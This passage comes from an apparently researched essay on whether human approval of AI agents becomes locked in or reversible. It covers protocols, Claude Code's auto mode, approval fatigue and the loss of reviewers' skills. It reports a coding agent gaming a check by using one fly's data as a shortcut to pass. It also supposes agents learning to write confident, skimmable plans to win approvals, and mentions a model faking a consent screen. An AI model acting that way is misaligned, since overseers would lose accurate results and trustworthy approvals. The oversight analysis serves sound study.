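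The best evidence in favour of keeping a person involved comes from breast cancer screening. The Swedish MASAI trial assigned more than 105,000 women either to standard screening, where two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI, where two radiologists read the scans the AI scored as riskiest and one read the rest. The radiologists could see what the AI had marked. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that screening with AI detected 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. In 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported that cancers found between screenings were no more common in the AI group, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76. The trial shows that one reader with AI can replace two without it for most scans. No group had its scans read by AI alone, so the trial can't show whether the remaining radiologist was necessary.

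A law requiring two human readers would have prevented this improvement, while a law requiring one would have allowed it. But the single-reader law would make it harder to find out whether AI could safely read some scans alone. Mandates are least likely to do lasting damage if they allow trials of this kind, with both more and less supervision.

### Oversight as a right to be heard

Defenders of mandatory oversight reply that it serves purposes besides accuracy. A person who has lost a job or been refused a loan may want to explain circumstances the software never considered, have someone with authority listen, and know who is responsible. On this view, a human decision-maker is worth having even if she makes slightly more mistakes, as a court hearing is worth having even if a statistical model could predict the verdict. Article 26 supports these purposes by requiring deployers of Annex III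 systems to tell people when the system makes or helps make decisions about them, since people can't contest decisions they don't know about.

The reply is persuasive, and it affects what counts as lock-in. If voters want a right to be heard, a law that preserves it for fifty years isn't locked in merely because software has become more accurate. But a hearing helps only if the reviewer can change the result, and Green's objection still applies when the reviewer can't. A right to be heard also doesn't require a person to take part in every decision.

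Suppose a lender handles 10,000 applications and refuses 3,000, and 150 of the people it refuses ask for a review. Checking every application for 20 minutes would take about 3,300 hours. Giving each of the 150 a two-hour review would take 300 hours, and the reviewer would have time to listen. But people who are poor, busy or unsure of their rights are less likely to ask, so errors against them would go unnoticed. The lender could spend another 200 hours re-examining 100 of the other refusals, chosen at random, to estimate how often the software wrongly refuses people who never complain, which it can't learn from the appeals.

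## Do the defaults in agent software and protocols stick?

The EU took about eight months to postpone its oversight rules, which is quick for a legislature. A single update from a software company can change how closely people supervise its agent, for every customer who never picked a setting. A default might therefore be the easiest early choice to undo, but only if the company can act alone and its customers haven't built much around the old setting.

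### Why people leave a default alone

Suppose a firm installs a bill-paying agent that asks for approval before each payment. The firm may keep that setting because nobody gets round to changing it, or because it takes the setting as advice, assuming the vendor knows which is safer. Once its auditor and bank expect approvals and its training manual includes them, a manager who wants to turn approvals off has to change those arrangements too. The same reasons would favour keeping approvals off if the agent had come that way.

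If approvals are off by default, the user can leave them off without doing anything, but if they are on, she has to answer one request after another, and each request reminds her that she could turn them off. For *Let the Agent Do It*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents. One preferred blanket permission because otherwise "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Inertia should therefore do more to preserve an autonomous default than a supervised one.

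A vendor can change its own settings, but a change to a protocol takes full effect only when the software at both ends adopts it. Protocols are therefore harder to change than settings, but a protocol can lock in supervision or autonomy only if it determines who has to approve what.

### What "SHOULD" requires

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects AI agents to outside tools such as databases and email. The agent runs inside a program called the client, which sends requests to servers that offer the tools. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools*, "there SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny these requests. Clients should also show users which tools the agent can reach and ask them to confirm operations. But the same page mandates no particular way for users to interact with the agent.

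That page belongs to the version dated 28 July 2026. The Model Context Protocol text from 2024 has the same recommendation, word for word.

In internet standards, "MUST" marks a requirement, and "SHOULD" marks a recommendation that a developer may set aside for a good reason. MCP requires servers to check their inputs and control access, but only recommends that clients ask for confirmation before sensitive operations. A developer with a good reason never to ask can therefore still follow the protocol. The server would be unlikely to notice, because a request contains the tool's name, the inputs and details of the client software, but no required field that records whether a person agreed.

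This probably explains why the recommendation has lasted. A company that offers a database through MCP can use the same server for supervised and unattended agents, so firms could switch between the two without anyone rewriting the recommendation.

The maintainers did rewrite much of the rest. In the July release (Model Context Protocol, 2026), they removed the opening exchange between client and server and stopped using sessions, which broke some existing software. Developers download the main MCP toolkits nearly half a billion times a month, yet the maintainers updated four of them on release day. Features they are retiring will keep working for at least twelve months. Developers had asked for the new design because it makes servers easier to run at scale, so the release shows that a large group can change together when most members expect to gain. A rule requiring proof of human approval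 would be harder to introduce, since firms that run agents unattended would lose from it.

The July release also made supervision easier in one respect. A server can now respond to a request by asking the user for confirmation, without holding a connection open while it waits. Supabase, a database company, welcomed this as a way to have users confirm the cost of a new project, or a query that would delete data, before its tools act. This partly fills the gap that Cheng and Cheng identified, because a tool's owner can now ask for a person's answer. But servers don't have to ask, and they rely on the client to pass the question to a person.

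### One purchase in two modes

The current specification of Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, supports both supervised and autonomous purchases.

Suppose Dana wants two concert tickets and has a shopping agent. In the "human present" mode, the agent finds two seats at $140 each, and the ticket seller sends it a signed order with the exact seats and price. The agent then prepares two documents, called mandates. The checkout mandate authorises the order and is for the seller. The payment mandate authorises the payment and is for the wallet or bank that holds Dana's card. A consent screen shows Dana the order, and she signs both mandates. The wallet checks the payment mandate and releases the payment details. The seller checks that the checkout mandate matches the order it created, and the payment goes through. The agent collects receipts for the order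 and the payment.

In the "human not present" mode, Dana signs before the tickets go on sale. Her mandates set limits, such as two tickets to this concert at no more than $150 each. They also name the agent's cryptographic key, so that other software can't use them, and AP2 recommends that they expire as soon as the task allows. When the sale opens, the agent chooses seats at $140 and signs the final mandates itself. The seller and the wallet receive Dana's limits with the agent's order, compare the two, and would refuse the order if the seats cost $160. The agent can't try another order unless they have rejected the first.

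In both modes, AP2 requires the consent screen to run on ordinary, predictable code, with no part of it depending on a language model. AP2 treats the agent as a possible attacker, and a model that controlled the screen could show Dana one order while collecting her signature for another. The rule is a "MUST", so a company that lets its agent present the consent screen isn't following the protocol. However, AP2 also lets sellers and wallets rely on a list of agent providers they trust instead of the buyer's own signature.

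Switching between the modes is easy because the seller and the wallet always receive the same final mandates, and only the method of checking them differs. Dana could approve a flight herself and leave the concert tickets to her agent. AP2's designers note that an ordinary online checkout can often replace the human-present mode, so supervised shopping would survive if AP2 failed, but autonomous shopping needs something like it. AP2 mainly removes an obstacle to autonomy and leaves supervision available, although sellers could later reserve their fastest sales channels for agents that sign for themselves. Banks could push the other way by refusing orders that only an agent has signed.

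How well a signed limit works depends on the person who sets it. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that people wrote in advance stopped less overreach than either case-by-case approval or automatic review. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", then approved most of the overreach when the agent asked. Dana would probably do better, because a limit on the price of a ticket is easier to write than a rule for a whole day's work, but a buyer who signs for "anything useful under $5,000" might not.

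### Many standards groups, no settled rule

Google has handed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for its passkey standards, which replace passwords. In April, the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced that it would develop specifications for purchases by agents, starting from AP2 and Verifiable Intent, a compatible framework that Mastercard built with Google. Members from Visa and Mastercard chair the payments group, according to the FIDO Alliance. *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes both contributions as a foundation for the group to evaluate and develop, so the final rules could differ from the ones Dana's agent followed. AP2 gained its autonomous mode only in the version that Google announced in April, as Nawrocki (2026) reported in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*.

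The card networks are building similar controls. Visa's *Security and Trust* describes a customer who tells an agent to buy a pair of shoes for no more than $100. In the example, Visa's network then checks the purchase against that limit in real time. A system like this can work without anyone approving the final purchase.

Other groups overlap with FIDO's. In August, about two dozen firms joined a group to standardise how agents obtain authorisation to pay (Adams, *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group*, 2026). In September, Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Ant International began work on common standards for identifying agents, while each kept its own risk controls (The Straits Times, *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework*, 2026). EMVCo, the body behind the standard for chip cards, is developing a way for the companies that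 handle a card payment to learn what the customer authorised, which is information they don't routinely exchange today (PYMNTS, *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments*, 2026).

PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for one protocol to win, because there probably won't be a single winner. Supporting several standards is expensive, but for now it also keeps any one protocol from locking in human supervision or full autonomy. As long as each network keeps its own risk controls, it can decide when a purchase needs human approval and change that rule without consulting the others. That freedom could shrink quickly, since Visa and Mastercard are involved in at least three of these efforts. If the two agreed on a shared rule about human approval, few merchants could ignore it.

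### How Claude Code's default gave way

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for permission by default before most actions that edited files, ran commands or used the network, though users could turn these requests off. Anthropic could change this default without anyone else's agreement.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) showed that users moved away from this default as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved all of the agent's actions about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newcomers. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops.) Anthropic interpreted this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them, and argued that a law requiring approval of every action would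 add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

Growing trust may not be the whole explanation. People who disliked the agent probably stopped using it before their 750th session, and experienced users may have interrupted more because they attempted harder tasks. It's also unclear how many of them were monitoring the agent. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which is easy to watch, but by January the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, long enough for a user to leave and stop supervising.

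By the summer, many users had overridden the default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests and that 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. As of June, about half of command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without a request, and most of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. In total, 62% had either bypassed the checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for commands.

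On 14 August, Anthropic began replacing the old default on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans with "auto mode", in which an automatic reviewer approves or blocks actions in the user's place. It also stopped charging customers on those plans for the reviewer's computing costs. Large organisations got more time, but auto mode is now the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Organisations set up to comply with HIPAA, the American health privacy law, still start in manual mode, as do runs that no user is attending. Users who had already saved a different default keep it.

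### Did approval catch anything?

Anthropic justified the change mainly with an experiment on 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment, and once per session a clearly dangerous command replaced the one in an ordinary permission request. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the automatic reviewer blocked 937 (89%). The reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed 6 that testers had rejected. Testers also showed approval fatigue, catching about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

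Hsu and colleagues recommend this kind of test for human reviewers, and the gap is so large that the direction of the result is probably right. But Anthropic sells the agent and designed the comparison. The testers also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and a developer who could lose her own work might read more carefully than a paid tester working on someone else's code.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those where users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the difference could partly reflect the kind of work they were doing. For example, a developer working on a live database might be more likely to keep approvals on, and mistakes there would also do more damage.

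Independent studies support the general finding that people don't read these requests closely. Salerno and colleagues surveyed 115 practitioners. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports that only 3 of 16 participants read such requests carefully, while 13 used "Always Allow" to make them go away. A sample of 16 is very small, and the survey relies on self-reports. The gap between the 47.7% who say they read carefully and the 13.6% catch rate suggests that people overestimate their attention, though the two figures come from different groups of people.

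Turning off approval requests is also risky. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that in 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval of everything. The paper attributes much of this to the number of requests, which can reach hundreds in a session. In 31 reports, some of which also involved automatic approval, the request was uninformative, for instance because it showed a short command that would run a long script. The counts don't show whether automatic approval made accidents more likely, since nobody knows how many sessions without incidents also used it.

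An invented example shows why the old default was hard to defend. A developer answers 200 requests a day at ten seconds each, which takes 33 minutes. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous and she catches 13.6% of those, she would stop one dangerous command in roughly 74,000 requests, which would take her about 200 hours. That might still be worthwhile if the command would have destroyed a company's customer records, but she would approve about six other dangerous commands for each one she stopped.

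Anthropic's experiment didn't test an agent that asks less often. If the software asked this developer about only the four riskiest actions each day, she could spend two minutes on each and be done in eight. Some evidence suggests that people do pay attention to larger questions. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may have rejected many plans because they wanted something different, not because they saw a danger, so the figure doesn't show that they would catch a harmful one. Still, the experiment is better evidence against constant requests for approval than against human approval in general.

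### Where approval survived

Developers who let an agent work alone often still check what it produces. At Adobe and Nuro, which use auto mode, agents work unattended and engineers review the finished changes. In *Where Accountability Lives*, Farrag and Saber (2026) compared four coding agents' documented rules for merging an agent's work into the main codebase. Two products required a person to act before the merge. The third, Cursor, let an agent approve changes below a risk threshold set by the customer, though the vendor's terms still made the user responsible for evaluating the code. The fourth only advised a check. The four vendors hadn't settled on a common default for this stage.

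A similar pattern appears in the library of fifty reusable "loops" that Macedo examined. Only one relied mainly on a human checkpoint, but 36% included human approval somewhere, mostly before actions that were destructive, financial, external or in live systems. People still start 78% of the loops by hand. These percentages are rough because they come from a single public catalogue whose contents were classified by one researcher.

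Many practitioners also say they would limit what agents can do. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 56.1% said they would never give an agent full administrator rights, and 61.7% would never give it access to sensitive data, though 98.1% were comfortable letting it read files. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review important changes to live systems.

Supervision thus lasted best where it was infrequent and applied to actions that are hard to undo. It failed as a default for every command because most commands were harmless and users could quickly bypass approval requests.

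### Will the new default last longer?

The old default of asking for approval gave way even though all the usual reasons defaults last were present. Inertia kept some users on it, since most sessions weren't fully automatic even among experienced users. Anthropic also implicitly recommended approval until August. But each request inconvenienced users, who could turn the requests off, and Anthropic could see from its own data that almost everyone said yes.

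Auto mode doesn't have this weakness. Users who are content with it have little reason to think about it, and the product's design favours it. In manual mode, a request to approve a command can include an option to approve it and switch to auto mode. Users who start in auto mode by default see one notice about it, the first time. Anthropic also shows many users who had saved another default a one-time prompt asking whether they want to change it. Fewer people will probably switch back to approvals than switched away from them.

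Auto mode isn't yet locked in as the default. A user can leave it with a keystroke, an administrator can turn it off for a whole organisation, and Anthropic could restore the old default in an update. The evidence so far also suggests that auto mode is safer than the approvals it replaced, so it may not be shutting out a better alternative. The default would become a problem if agents later met dangers that an attentive person would notice and the automatic reviewer would miss.

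Anthropic's comparison of real sessions worked because many people still approved actions by hand. As fewer people do, those who remain will be less typical, and the comparison will be less informative. Anthropic could repeat its experiment with planted commands, but that measures only the dangers somebody thought to plant.

Anthropic names some customers that are arranging their work around auto mode. The health company Garner Health has made it the default for all 550 of its employees. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, runs research agents overnight so that their work is ready for review by morning. If Nuro went back to approving each command, an agent could stop at its first request and wait until someone came in.

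## What does it cost to change a workflow built around agents?

Nuro could change its setting back at no cost, but its overnight runs depend on the current setting. The main expense in changing an arrangement usually comes from what a firm has organised around it, such as staff, skills, records and supplier agreements.

### Bringing the reviewers back

Suppose a firm pays 200 supplier invoices a day. Each takes three minutes to check, so its two clerks spend a combined ten hours a day checking them. The firm hands the job to an unattended agent and the clerks leave. Since extra invoices no longer mean extra work, the firm starts buying from many more small suppliers, and four years later it pays 1,500 invoices a day. Then forged invoices get through, and the firm wants its clerks back. Checking every invoice now takes 75 hours a day, so the firm needs ten clerks instead of two, and going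 back costs much more than it would have in the first year.

The clerks could check only the riskiest 5% of invoices, which would take less than four hours a day, but the people who knew which ones were risky have left. One of them knew that a certain supplier never billed before the tenth of the month, and nobody wrote it down. Working with agents may encourage people to record more of what they know. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), a survey of 331 developers at Microsoft, describes developers turning their unspoken knowledge into written context and standards for the AI to follow. A firm with such notes could use them to train new reviewers if the notes were still accurate.

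A single firm can also hire experienced reviewers from competitors that still employ them, but this stops working if most of the industry has automated the same task. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) argues that if AI reduces the demand for junior developers and weakens the training of those who are hired, fewer people will later be able to verify difficult work. A junior whose training suffers in 2025 wouldn't be expected to do senior work until 2030–2035, so employers might not notice the shortage until years after its cause. This is a forecast, and the shortage would matter less if agents came to need less checking.

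Processes timed for machines are another obstacle. Suppose an agent settles a disputed order in eight steps that take ten minutes in total. If a person has to approve each step and usually answers within half an hour, the same job could take more than four hours. A trading partner whose software cancels any order left unconfirmed for an hour would have to change its system before the firm could bring back human approval.

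The firm may also depend on one vendor. In *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, Schieferdecker (2026) describes how agents that build software also produce plans, stored memory and logs that guide their later work, and expects that control over how software is made will become strategic. If all this material is in one vendor's format and the vendor offers no approval step, a firm that wants one must either move everything elsewhere or persuade the vendor to add it. Dependence on a vendor can also lock in supervision, since a customer of Microsoft's Payables Agent would need another product to post invoices unattended.

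### What a reviewer has to notice

Even an expert can find it hard to tell what an agent has done. In *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), Passi and Singh studied a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on routine analyses. In one test, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The laboratory normally averages each fly's speed and then averages across the flies, but the agent used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin. The team discovered the shortcut only when it reviewed the agent's steps.

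Passi and Singh divide overseers' work into auditing a finished run, monitoring one in progress, and steering an agent before it starts by setting limits and giving instructions. Auditing can take far longer than the answer seems to justify. Researchers asked Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, which two American cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, someone would need half an hour to read them and check a one-line answer. Asking an agent to explain itself is quicker but less reliable, because the explanation may be incomplete or wrong.

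Monitoring works best when an expert knows which sign to look for. The laboratory's lead researcher checks one analysis of walking flies by looking at a graph of the left and right legs, which should move alternately. If they don't, something has gone wrong. But the graph can look normal even when every label is one frame late, an error that occurs when an agent moves data between two programming languages that number frames differently. Steering also requires judgment, because the agent guesses at whatever the instructions leave out, but a scientist who gives too many instructions ends up doing much of the work herself.

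These examples come from researchers whose job was to test agents, so they had more time to look than a clerk with a queue would. If even they could miss a shortcut at first, a firm that simply names someone as reviewer will probably get nominal oversight. Passi and Singh recommend giving overseers time, training, access to logs, and the authority to halt an agent or order a new run. A firm returning to supervision would have to pay for all of that on top of the reviewers' salaries. Passi and Singh add that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people become complacent.

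### Bainbridge's irony

Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* in 1983. The more an automated system can do, the more its human operators lose the skills and awareness they need to take over. The machine does the routine work that would keep them in practice and leaves them the rare, difficult cases, where they most need that practice.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same thing is happening with agents, and that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person supervising an agent has fewer occasions to look for evidence or consider another view. She saves effort by assuming that the agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct if it passes its tests. They also suggest that the agent could adapt to her. If developers train agents partly on whether users approve their actions, approvals from tired reviewers would teach an agent to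 write confident plans that are easy to skim. They present this loop as a risk but don't show that it has occurred.

They group their remedies into six kinds:

- Strategic friction: reviewers record their own judgment before they see the agent's.
- Decision design: the agent asks less often and presents related actions together.
- Behavioural monitoring: the firm plants errors, or checks whether reviews are getting shorter while the approval rate stays the same.
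- Training and exercises: reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI.
- Workload and scheduling: reviewers take breaks, rotate between tasks and share long shifts.
- Role design: reviewers know the subject, don't benefit from approving, and have no output targets that punish careful reading.

Most of these remedies take time away from ordinary work. Half a day a week of unassisted practice, for example, would use a tenth of a reviewer's hours. Monitoring is also a form of workplace surveillance, and an employer could use the data to judge reviewers' performance. The remedies could keep supervision from becoming nominal, but they do little for a firm that has no reviewers left.

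Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan that is still unfolding, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. They also respond to the objection that better logs and explanations will solve the problem. They agree that better tools would help, but reply that a tired person may not use them well and that a wrong explanation can mislead that person further.

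The last objection is that better-aligned agents will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated this and that current rules and safety frameworks still require oversight. That is a good reason to maintain reviewers' skills now, but it doesn't show that firms will still need reviewers in ten years. If agents made fewer mistakes than any reviewer, a firm would lose little when its reviewers' skills declined. Paying to maintain those skills could then help to lock in supervision.

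### Doctors before and after AI

The argument depends on how much skill people lose, and the most direct measurements come from colonoscopy. Doctors use a camera to look for growths in the bowel, including adenomas, which can become cancer. In late 2021 four Polish centres introduced software that points out suspicious spots during the examination, and used it in only some examinations. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the change with those from the three months after, as Zhou (2025) explains in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the software arrived and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards.

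The earlier and later examinations were of different patients, so differences between the two groups could explain some of the drop. Zhou notes that it isn't clear whether all the later patients were randomly assigned to examinations without AI, and that the study doesn't report how long doctors spent looking. The later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, which makes the drop more convincing. But the average number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before, 0.063 after). Budzyń and his co-author Marcin Romańczyk said that most of the doctors showed the decline, according to The Hospitalist, but Zhou notes there were too few examinations to analyse doctors individually.

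In a Norwegian trial, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had the software, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The trial counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a similar but not identical measure.

| Doctors | Before AI | While AI was in use | After AI was removed |
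|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 22.4% (examinations without AI) | Not measured |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% (examinations with AI) | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% (examinations with AI) | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last stages in either group. Among the experienced doctors, three did better at the end than at the start and three did worse. The two studies can both be right. The Polish doctors worked without the software on some days while still using it on others, so they may have become used to its help, an effect that could fade once the software is gone for good. But the Norwegian trial was small, and some of the less experienced doctors did only a few examinations in the last stage. The software also made no measurable difference to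 the experienced Norwegians while they had it, so they may never have relied on it.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a wider review of AI and clinical reasoning, relies on the Polish study for the claim that unassisted skill declines, and concludes that such evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting the effect is. The Norwegian result is more relevant to a firm that wants to bring people back, and it is encouraging. But the doctors in both studies kept performing colonoscopies themselves, so neither study shows what a clerk would have forgotten after five years without looking at an invoice.

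### Programmers who didn't write the code

Studies of programmers mostly measure what people fail to learn when AI does the work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 developers to complete two tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant, and then everyone took a quiz without one. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, and the AI group wasn't significantly faster at the tasks. The gap was largest on debugging questions, according to Anthropic, which sells coding agents and so had no commercial reason to exaggerate the result. Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Those who let it write the code and then worked to understand it averaged 86%, while those who handed everything over averaged 39%. But the study sorted the 26 AI users into six such patterns, so each average rests on very few people.

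Students who use AI often produce better work but understand it less. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students with AI scored 0.89 on a coding task, compared with 0.69 for students without it. Two days later, the students who had used AI scored 0.39 on a test of what they remembered, and the others scored 0.52. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 students built a small browser game. Some used an agent that edited their code, and others used a chatbot that offered only short, generic examples. The students with the agent finished the game more accurately but did much worse on questions about their own code. With an agent, weaker students did as well on the game as stronger ones, so an employer who looked only at finished work couldn't tell which of them would make a good reviewer.

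Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, came closer to testing what a reviewer does. Their 35 participants included students, academics and professional developers. Each wrote one short program alone and another with an AI chatbot, and read only the description of a third. They then searched all three programs for planted errors.

| Program | Time to write | Time spent searching | Planted errors found |
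|---|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 24 min 41 s | 2 min 3 s | 88.5% |
| Written with AI | 14 min 31 s | 2 min 33 s | 80% |
| Never seen before | – | 4 min 8 s | 66.9% |

For programs this small, AI was worth using. It saved about ten minutes of writing and added half a minute of searching for errors, although people found somewhat fewer of them. The figures for unfamiliar code matter more to a firm whose agents have written everything, because anyone it asks to take over is reading the code for the first time. If a system contained 10,000 pieces of code like these, one person would need about 690 hours, or four months of full-time work, to read them all once, and would miss a third of the errors at the rate in the experiment. A real system would probably be harder to read because its parts depend on each other, but a real reviewer could also run tests and ask another AI for help, which the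 participants couldn't do while searching.

Instead of reading everything, people can run tests each time the agent changes the code. But an agent can pass a test in a way nobody intended, as in the fruit fly example. Somebody also has to know the work well enough to decide what to test.

There is much less evidence about experienced programmers losing skills they already have. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that controlled studies mostly cover students and novices, while usage data mostly cover skilled workers but don't show whether their skills change. Developers surveyed in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) said that with AI they reviewed fewer colleagues' changes, used a debugger less and more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do, but they reported practically no change in how often they found and fixed bugs. In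 the Microsoft survey, 36.9% of developers described doing work that had been beyond their reach, and some had learned new skills in the process. A firm might therefore lose people who know its old code and gain people who can pick up unfamiliar work quickly.

### Taking the reviewers out

Moving from supervision to autonomy also takes work, because somebody has to find every approval step in the firm's applications and work out what each one does. An approval that looks pointless may be the only thing that stops the firm from paying an invoice twice. If a firm has 40 such steps and an engineer needs two days to understand, replace and test each, the work takes 80 days.

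Reviewers also do work other than reviewing. A clerk who approves invoices may answer suppliers' questions, train new colleagues and notice when a department is overspending. If the firm removes her job along with the approval step, it has to reassign those duties or discover later that nobody is doing them. It may also owe her severance pay or the cost of retraining for another role.

Audit trails are hard to replace. An auditor who asks why a payment went out can now find the approver's name, a date and sometimes a note. Without an approver, the firm has to show which limits applied that day, which version of the agent ran and what information it had. The agent's log may contain all of this but be too long to use, as the Magentic-One example suggests. A cautious firm might run both systems for a year, paying for both the reviewers and the agent.

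People whose jobs depend on a requirement for human approval may oppose removing it, as physicians probably would if California tried to repeal its law on medical-necessity decisions. A union can resist by negotiating staffing levels or a say in new technology. Sometimes the employer can settle the matter with a one-off concession, such as guaranteeing jobs for current staff while leaving vacancies unfilled. A licensed profession has a more lasting interest in the requirement, because it also protects future members.

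Workers don't always defend supervision, though. Balepur's students preferred the agent even though they said they understood their code less well. Autonomy also creates jobs that people will want to keep. In the Microsoft survey, 12.4% of developers described new kinds of work building for agents and directing them, and they would have reason to resist a return to step-by-step approval.

Coding agents can find and rewrite old approval steps, so the software costs of moving to autonomy or back to supervision should fall. But they can't supply someone who has spent ten years judging invoices, so the cost of returning to supervision may fall less than the cost of moving to autonomy, or rise as experienced people retire. In the earlier example of firms that gain by matching their trading partners, if the cost of returning rose from 10 to 30, a firm would go back only once the autonomous share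 fell to 5%, instead of 25%.

### Organisations that changed their minds

Some organisations have gone back to using people, which suggests that returning is not always prohibitively expensive. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time human agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said Klarna was recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. He said the company had put too much weight on cost, which had lowered quality.

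Klarna's return to human service was partial, because the assistant continued to handle most chats. It was also relatively easy, because the company had never stopped offering human agents, and people can learn to answer questions about payments much faster than they can learn to read medical scans. The decision shows that a firm can restore human service within about a year of announcing its replacement, at least while it still has staff who know the work.

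Zhou describes an easier reversal at her own hospital, Stanford. Its endoscopy unit tried the polyp-detecting software for three months. During the trial, doctors found adenomas in 40.1% of examinations with the software and 41.8% without it, and the unit didn't continue using it. The doctors had nothing to relearn because they had been doing the examinations themselves throughout. Norway's doctors gave up the same brand of software just as easily at the end of their trial.

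All three organisations kept their skilled people while they tried the technology. These cases are good evidence that an early reversal can be cheap, but not that a firm could reverse cheaply ten years after its last reviewer left. Such a firm would also be less likely to appear among the reversals, because it might decide that going back would cost too much and accept the agent's mistakes.

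## What happened when earlier machines no longer needed an operator?

No one has yet seen how a firm fares ten years after its last human reviewer left, because AI agents are too new. Lifts, airliners, trains and cars have a longer record, and all of them depended on people whose work engineers later automated or are trying to automate. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, by contrast, officials dropped human checks on welfare debts and restored them only after a legal defeat. We can tell whether any of these arrangements was locked in only if we know when the alternative began to work in practice, which is often later than when it was invented.

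### Lift operators

Early lift operators controlled the car by hand, stopped it level with the floor and managed the doors. Inventors soon tried to let passengers control the lift. The New York engineer Charles Ongley applied for patents on an electrically controlled lift in 1887 and 1888 and received five in September 1889, according to Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*. Yet New York still had 35,000 lift operators in 1950, according to *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction*, a November 1963 news report.

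Push buttons replaced only part of a lift operator's job, so the sixty-year delay is probably a less severe case of lock-in than it looks. The lift engineer Stephen Nichols, quoted in The Health Care Blog, dates electronic signal control to 1924, automatic doors to 1948 and the first operatorless lift to 1950, in an office building in Dallas. Simpler push-button lifts existed long before that, so he probably means the first fully automatic system. Elevator World's *The Same as It Was* explains that until then, operators still had essential tasks even in partly automated lifts, and their presence reassured passengers. In a busy office building, an operator was probably the better choice until about 1950.

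Popular histories give much of the credit for the change to operatorless lifts to a strike by New York's lift operators in late September 1945. By the fifth day, thousands of people couldn't work, the War Labor Board had persuaded both sides to accept arbitration, and Mayor La Guardia was appealing to the strikers over the radio (Timaru Herald, *Lift Workers' Strike*, 1945). Gizmodo reports that the strike kept 1.5 million office workers from their jobs and cost the city $100 million in lost taxes.

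The strike gave building owners a strong reason to want automatic lifts, but it can't have ended the job alone, since 35,000 operators were still working five years later. The number of operators fell once owners could buy the complete system. By November 1963 only 10,000 remained, a drop of 71% in thirteen years, and the president of their union expected the job to disappear from the city within a decade.

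Some passengers resisted lifts without operators. According to the lift historian Lee Gray, people walked in, looked around and walked straight out to find the operator. In 1963 some young women in New York still refused to board an empty car, and waited until perhaps half a dozen people were inside. They may have feared being alone with a stranger more than the machine. In that case the operator had also provided security, which automatic doors couldn't provide.

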